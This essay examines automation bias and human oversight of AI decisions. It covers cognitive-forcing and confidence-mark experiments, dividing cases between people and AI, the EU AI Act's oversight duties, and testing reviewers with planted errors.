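In March 2026, the technology policy think tank ITIF criticised both the motive behind an AI poll by Blue Rose Research and the design of its questions. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls the poll's report "a Democratic Party messaging document", noting that its last slide identifies the rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats". ITIF considers the question design the more fundamental problem. The charge about motive gives readers a reason to look at the questions, but they have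 to examine the questions themselves to tell whether they were misleading. Pointing to ITIF's own interests in reply would not make the questions any better or worse.

An exchange about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments shows how to keep a complaint about bias separate from a judgment of the evidence. Announcing the results, Hoes wrote that people "consistently prioritize current threats" over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which takes extinction seriously, called the phrase "beyond obnoxious and totally inappropriate" and treated it as a sign of bias, but still accepted the result: "The finding remains the finding." If Hoes was inclined to dismiss talk of extinction, a finding that such talk does no harm is more credible, because it isn't the one that inclination would favour. The finding also suited the critic, however, so accepting it was an easier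 test of fairness than accepting an unwelcome result from an opponent would have been.

People notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross named it in 2002, after finding that people rated themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average American. One explanation is that people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward, where they find sincere reasons and no sign of bias. For example, Roy-Stang and Davies mention that people underestimate how much repetition affects beliefs, especially their own.

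The blind spot may help to explain why each side in the debate explains the other's views psychologically. *Why They Disagree* includes the argument that public fear of AI comes from culture and fiction rather than a rational assessment of the risks. Trippenbach and colleagues, who are convinced that the danger is real, attribute the public's lack of alarm to a fear of thinking about death and a poor grasp of exponential growth. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message, but credit their own side's belief to logical analysis and expert support. Their test showed which messages mobilise people, but not why the extinction message failed. Some participants may have avoided thinking about death, while others may have considered the argument and found it unconvincing.

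## What reduces these errors, and what the law expects of human overseers

People notice bias in others more easily than in themselves, so teaching them about bias may do little to improve their own decisions. Designers and employers can also change the steps people follow to reach a decision.

| When the remedy acts | Remedy | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | Training and warnings | What people know about the AI's errors and their own |
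| Before the AI's answer appears | Cognitive forcing | Whether people form a judgment of their own |
| Alongside the answer | Confidence marks, evidence | Which answers people check |
| After the decision | Accountability, incentives, feedback | How hard people try, and what they learn |
| When someone assigns the cases | Division of labour | Whether a person judges the case at all |

A good remedy makes people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Suppose an AI gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones. A warning that makes reviewers 20 percentage points less likely to accept any answer will lead them to catch 10 more errors, but also to reject 190 more right answers. A tool that affects only their response to wrong answers could help them catch the same 10 errors without rejecting any more right answers. The warning and the tool would look equally effective in an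 experiment that showed people only wrong answers.

### Thinking first

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that medicine and aviation used such measures before AI, including checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

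Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient in three quarters of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With cognitive forcing, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

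| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but they still did far worse on those questions than people without AI. It made almost no difference to overall accuracy. As a rough estimate from the figures, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% of the time with forcing. That gap could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 80% of the time, because the small loss when the AI is right would outweigh the larger gain when it is wrong.

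Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the system more, so a company that chooses a design by user satisfaction may choose one that makes people more likely to accept the AI's errors.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a less encouraging trial. In it, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it worse in steps. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of each sound also came from a different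 recording. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others classified the sound themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants followed its wrong answers 42% of the time. Forcing participants to answer before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what a remedy should produce.

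The accuracy of participants' first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so those who answered first must have given up correct answers to agree with a failing AI. Their confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% may have led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had got worse, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked about changes.

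Ten cases may be too few for one person to notice a decline. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26% of cases, or 44% if the AI's accuracy falls to 60%. In ten cases, that is about two extra disagreements, which could easily be luck. A hospital that counts disagreements over 1,000 cases will see about 440 instead of 260. The small number of cases doesn't explain the last block, where the same physician would disagree with the AI eight times out of ten. The decline was also much faster than most real failures would be.

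Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Forcing people to answer first gives them a judgment to compare with the AI's, but they still have to decide which to believe. It may still be worthwhile because, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, doctors who keep making their own diagnoses may keep the skill.

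### Marks that show which answers to doubt

People who can't check all of an AI's advice need to know which parts to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted by Qazi and colleagues in June 2026, follows up their trial of planted errors in ChatGPT's advice. The researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six fictitious patient cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, and a confidence score with a coloured mark for each recommendation.

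According to the trial's registration, three AI models rate their confidence in a recommendation, and the average determines the colour. Red means the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange means it is higher but below 100%, and green means it is 100%. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The score combines all six cases, so we can't tell from it whether the physicians rejected more wrong advice, made better use of right advice, or both. The physicians also saw the general accuracy figure and the coloured marks together, so either could have produced the benefit. In Buçinca's experiment, adding the AI's confidence to its explanation when the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

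The result also depends on how well the marks identify errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and physicians catch 15 of them (30%) without marks. Suppose also that with marks, they catch 60% of the errors marked red but only 10% of the unmarked errors, because they relax when they see no red.

| Share of errors marked red | Errors caught under a red mark | Other errors caught | Total out of 50 |
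|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | | | 15 |
| 80% | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| 40% | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 30% | 9 | 3.5 | 12.5 |

With these numbers, marks that flag fewer than 40% of the errors are worse than no marks. False alarms also do harm, because a red mark on a correct answer gives physicians a reason to reject it.

The trial may overstate how well such marks would work in a hospital. The researchers planted the errors, and a model may detect an altered answer more easily than a mistake that models make themselves. All three models could miss a genuine error, particularly since one of them, GPT-5.1, also wrote the recommendations. Reserving green for complete confidence makes false reassurance rarer, but orange could reassure people too. A general accuracy figure can also be wrong. In the heart-sound trial, the 96% figure was false from the second block onward, if not earlier, and nobody corrected it.

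### Training, accountability, incentives and feedback

Knowing about a bias is often not enough to prevent it. Wilson and colleagues (1996) warned people that a number they had seen could influence their estimates, and it still did. Warnings also failed in the experiment on hindsight about a flood, and showing Beck's workers some wrong AI figures at the start didn't help either.

Longer training has a mixed record too. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites evidence that automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify what a system reports. The physicians in Qazi's first trial were still susceptible to planted errors after twenty hours of instruction. Training is more likely to help when it teaches a method for the specific task, such as counting cases, which helped the gynaecologists who had misread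 mammogram statistics.

Accountability can make people check more. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the idea that the students in the earlier flight task followed wrong instructions because they did not look at the gauges. Accountability would not help a reviewer who checks but can't recognise the error. A reviewer who expects blame only for accepting wrong answers also has a reason to reject correct ones.

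Studies often combine money and feedback, which makes it hard to tell which of them works. When Shaw and Nave offered both, people rejected more wrong answers. Beck offered a bonus without feedback and found no improvement, whereas participants in Jones's experiments learned from feedback to doubt an AI that was consistently wrong.

Even frequent feedback may not correct every error. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid participants for accuracy and told them after each judgment whether they had been right. The participants still gave the AI too little influence, and their accuracy hardly improved with practice.

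### Choosing which cases people should judge

If people use an AI's advice badly, an organisation can let the AI decide some cases and give the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues developed a method for dividing the cases and tested it on fact-checking.

The AI, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates, so that about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true. They then showed the estimates to 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements and could search the web. The resulting curve, V(x), is the share of judgments that people got right after seeing an estimate of x.

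An AI that decides alone will call a statement true if x is above 50% and false if it is below. It will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If that probability is higher than people's accuracy, V(x), the AI should decide, and otherwise a person should. At an estimate of 50%, the AI could only guess, but people were right 62% of the time, so people should decide those cases. At 81%, the AI would be right 81% of the time and people about 79%, so the AI should decide. People did better only when the estimate was between 33% and 69%.

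The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system produced it or which other cases they receive. This lets a designer predict the results of many arrangements from one set of data. Agarwal and colleagues tested the predictions in a second experiment with 80,000 judgments.

| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
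| People judge everything and see its estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, and people judge the rest without its estimates | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, and people judge the rest with its estimates | 74.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. People added something to the AI's work, but almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, and hardly any from showing people the AI's estimates for their cases.

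The researchers attributed people's underuse of the AI mainly to overconfidence in their own information. People gave the AI's estimates about the right weight, but 29% of the statements that participants in the first experiment called definitely false were true. In Agarwal's earlier study, radiologists had too little confidence in the AI instead, so the cause seems to vary between settings. Reduced effort mattered less. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly.

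The best division of work between people and AI changes as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people would still be given a substantial share of statements, though far fewer than before. Dividing the work this way would bring a negligible gain over letting the AI decide everything.

These results concern lay people and statements from Wikipedia, and the comparison counts every mistake equally. The AI is wrong on about 31% of statements at the edge of the range where it decides alone, and no person checks them. That may be acceptable for trivia but not for decisions about parole. A designer can give some errors more weight, but the method can't determine how much. The method also requires past cases with known answers and must be recalibrated when the cases change. Maximising average accuracy also doesn't preserve people's ability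 to catch the AI's errors, which is the problem Shi and colleagues found.

### What the EU AI Act requires

In some fields, the law limits how far an organisation can remove people from decisions. The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in education, hiring, asylum and criminal proceedings. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Articles 14 and 26 divide responsibility for oversight.

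| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is | The company that develops the system | The organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or employer |
| Main duty | Design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
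| Causes of automation bias it controls | The interface and the instructions | Workload, working conditions, training and the choice of staff |

Only providers have an explicit duty concerning automation bias, although deployers control many of its causes. A provider can display a clear warning, but it can't stop an employer from giving one person more cases than they can review carefully. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, because the training and support that Article 26 requires would otherwise make little sense. They also argue that a notice about automation bias is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

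These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until late 2027, only contracts can determine whether a human fallback actually exists.

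Even then, compliance will be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and the cause of a single bad decision is rarely clear. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of certain errors without AI and 40% with it. If a reviewer using the AI misses one, there is a three-in-four chance that they would have missed it without the AI. A court could learn more from an experiment that recreated the reviewer's working conditions, but this would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions reviewers received and how long reviewers spent on each decision.

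Often there isn't an agreed right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, ten women and ten men apply for a job, and an AI selects three women and four men for interview. The provider's test counts a selection as unfair if one group's rate is less than 80% of another's. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who accepts the list may be showing automation bias or may reasonably think that the numbers are too small to prove anything.

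The Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore design systems that encourage people to reject too many of the AI's outputs, which protects human control but can harm a patient or applicant whom the AI judged correctly. The Act also lets a provider decide for itself that a system is not high-risk because it only supports a human assessment, even though automation bias can give such a system a decisive influence.

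Companies are likely to prepare with checklists. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests asking whether each case has more than one overseer, and whether the overseers know about automation bias and can change a ranking. The answers describe how oversight is set up, but they do not measure how many errors the overseers catch.

### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

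Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms and found three kinds of rule: some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that a person be able to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Green objects that people mostly can't do what these rules expect. London police officers, for example, judged face-recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm would release, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

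Green adds that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives officials false comfort about a bad algorithm and shifts blame to the person using it. When Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and police leadership had chosen to use it.

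Courts can also cite human oversight to justify the use of a system. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that if judges may use a score only when they would have given the same sentence without it, there is no reason to use it.

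These examples show officials using human oversight to defend their systems, but it would take a comparison of similar agencies with and without an oversight rule to show that the officials would have rejected the systems without one. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms has more evidence behind it, although oversight does catch some errors. Green mentions a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In the heart-sound trial, the physicians were also more accurate than the AI once it had begun to fail.

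Another reply is that Article 14 requires more than the rules Green criticises. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. An organisation might try to satisfy Article 22 by having a clerk approve every decision without reading it. Under Article 14, overseers need not take part in every decision, but they must be able to intervene effectively. Article 14 therefore leaves room for a division of cases like the one Agarwal and colleagues propose.

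The reply only partly succeeds. A law that requires "effective" oversight does not make overseers effective, and Green has already made the same point about "meaningful" oversight. An organisation can also satisfy one law and break the other. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision because the score was decisive for the lender, even though a person had the final say.

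Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, reply by broadening what counts as oversight. A radiologist can correct a single report, developers can watch for a decline over thousands of reports, and a compliance officer can order them to retrain the system. Green's criticism concerns people who judge individual decisions as they are made, so it applies mainly to the radiologist. Green would also keep human oversight but make institutions responsible for it. Before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and the public would have to approve.

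The two proposals are compatible. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They differ from Green mostly on who has to produce evidence and when. Green's order is safer, because an agency that has already bought a system has a reason to find that its overseers are doing well.

### Testing whether oversight works

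Gaube and colleagues consider oversight successful if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish between taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so that the pair outperforms either alone. Schlicker and colleagues propose two simpler standards: people with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In their study, physicians with a good AI did no better than the AI alone, and physicians with a bad AI did worse than physicians alone.

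*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes that companies plant known errors among the outputs that employees review, measure how many of these errors the employees catch, and set thresholds at which the AI must hand over the decision. Neely is a consultant writing for executives and reports no trial of the idea. But airports already test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage, and Anthropic's test of permission requests used the same principle.

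The details determine whether such a test is worth anything:

- **Right answers.** The company also has to measure how often reviewers reject correct output.
- **Kinds of error.** Typing mistakes are easy to plant and easy to find, so the test also needs errors that only someone who knows the rules can recognise, the kind that Beck's workers mostly missed.
- **Frequency.** If errors normally occur in 1% of outputs and the test raises this to 20%, reviewers will probably find a larger share than they do in ordinary work.
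- **Numbers.** A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. With 50 out of 100, the range is 40% to 60%.

The last two requirements conflict. To plant 100 errors without raising the error rate by more than one percentage point, a company needs about 10,000 outputs. A large hospital group could pool results from many reviewers, but a small employer would need a shared test or evidence from the provider. The company must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

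Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing people under the actual oversight arrangement could become the "gold standard" for compliance with Article 14, but they doubt that lawmakers will require it for every high-risk system, because of the cost. As a cheaper alternative, they propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research, so that companies have to update their measures as the evidence changes. However, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their real work. Companies could help fill this gap by publishing their results from planted errors in real workplaces, including the bad results.
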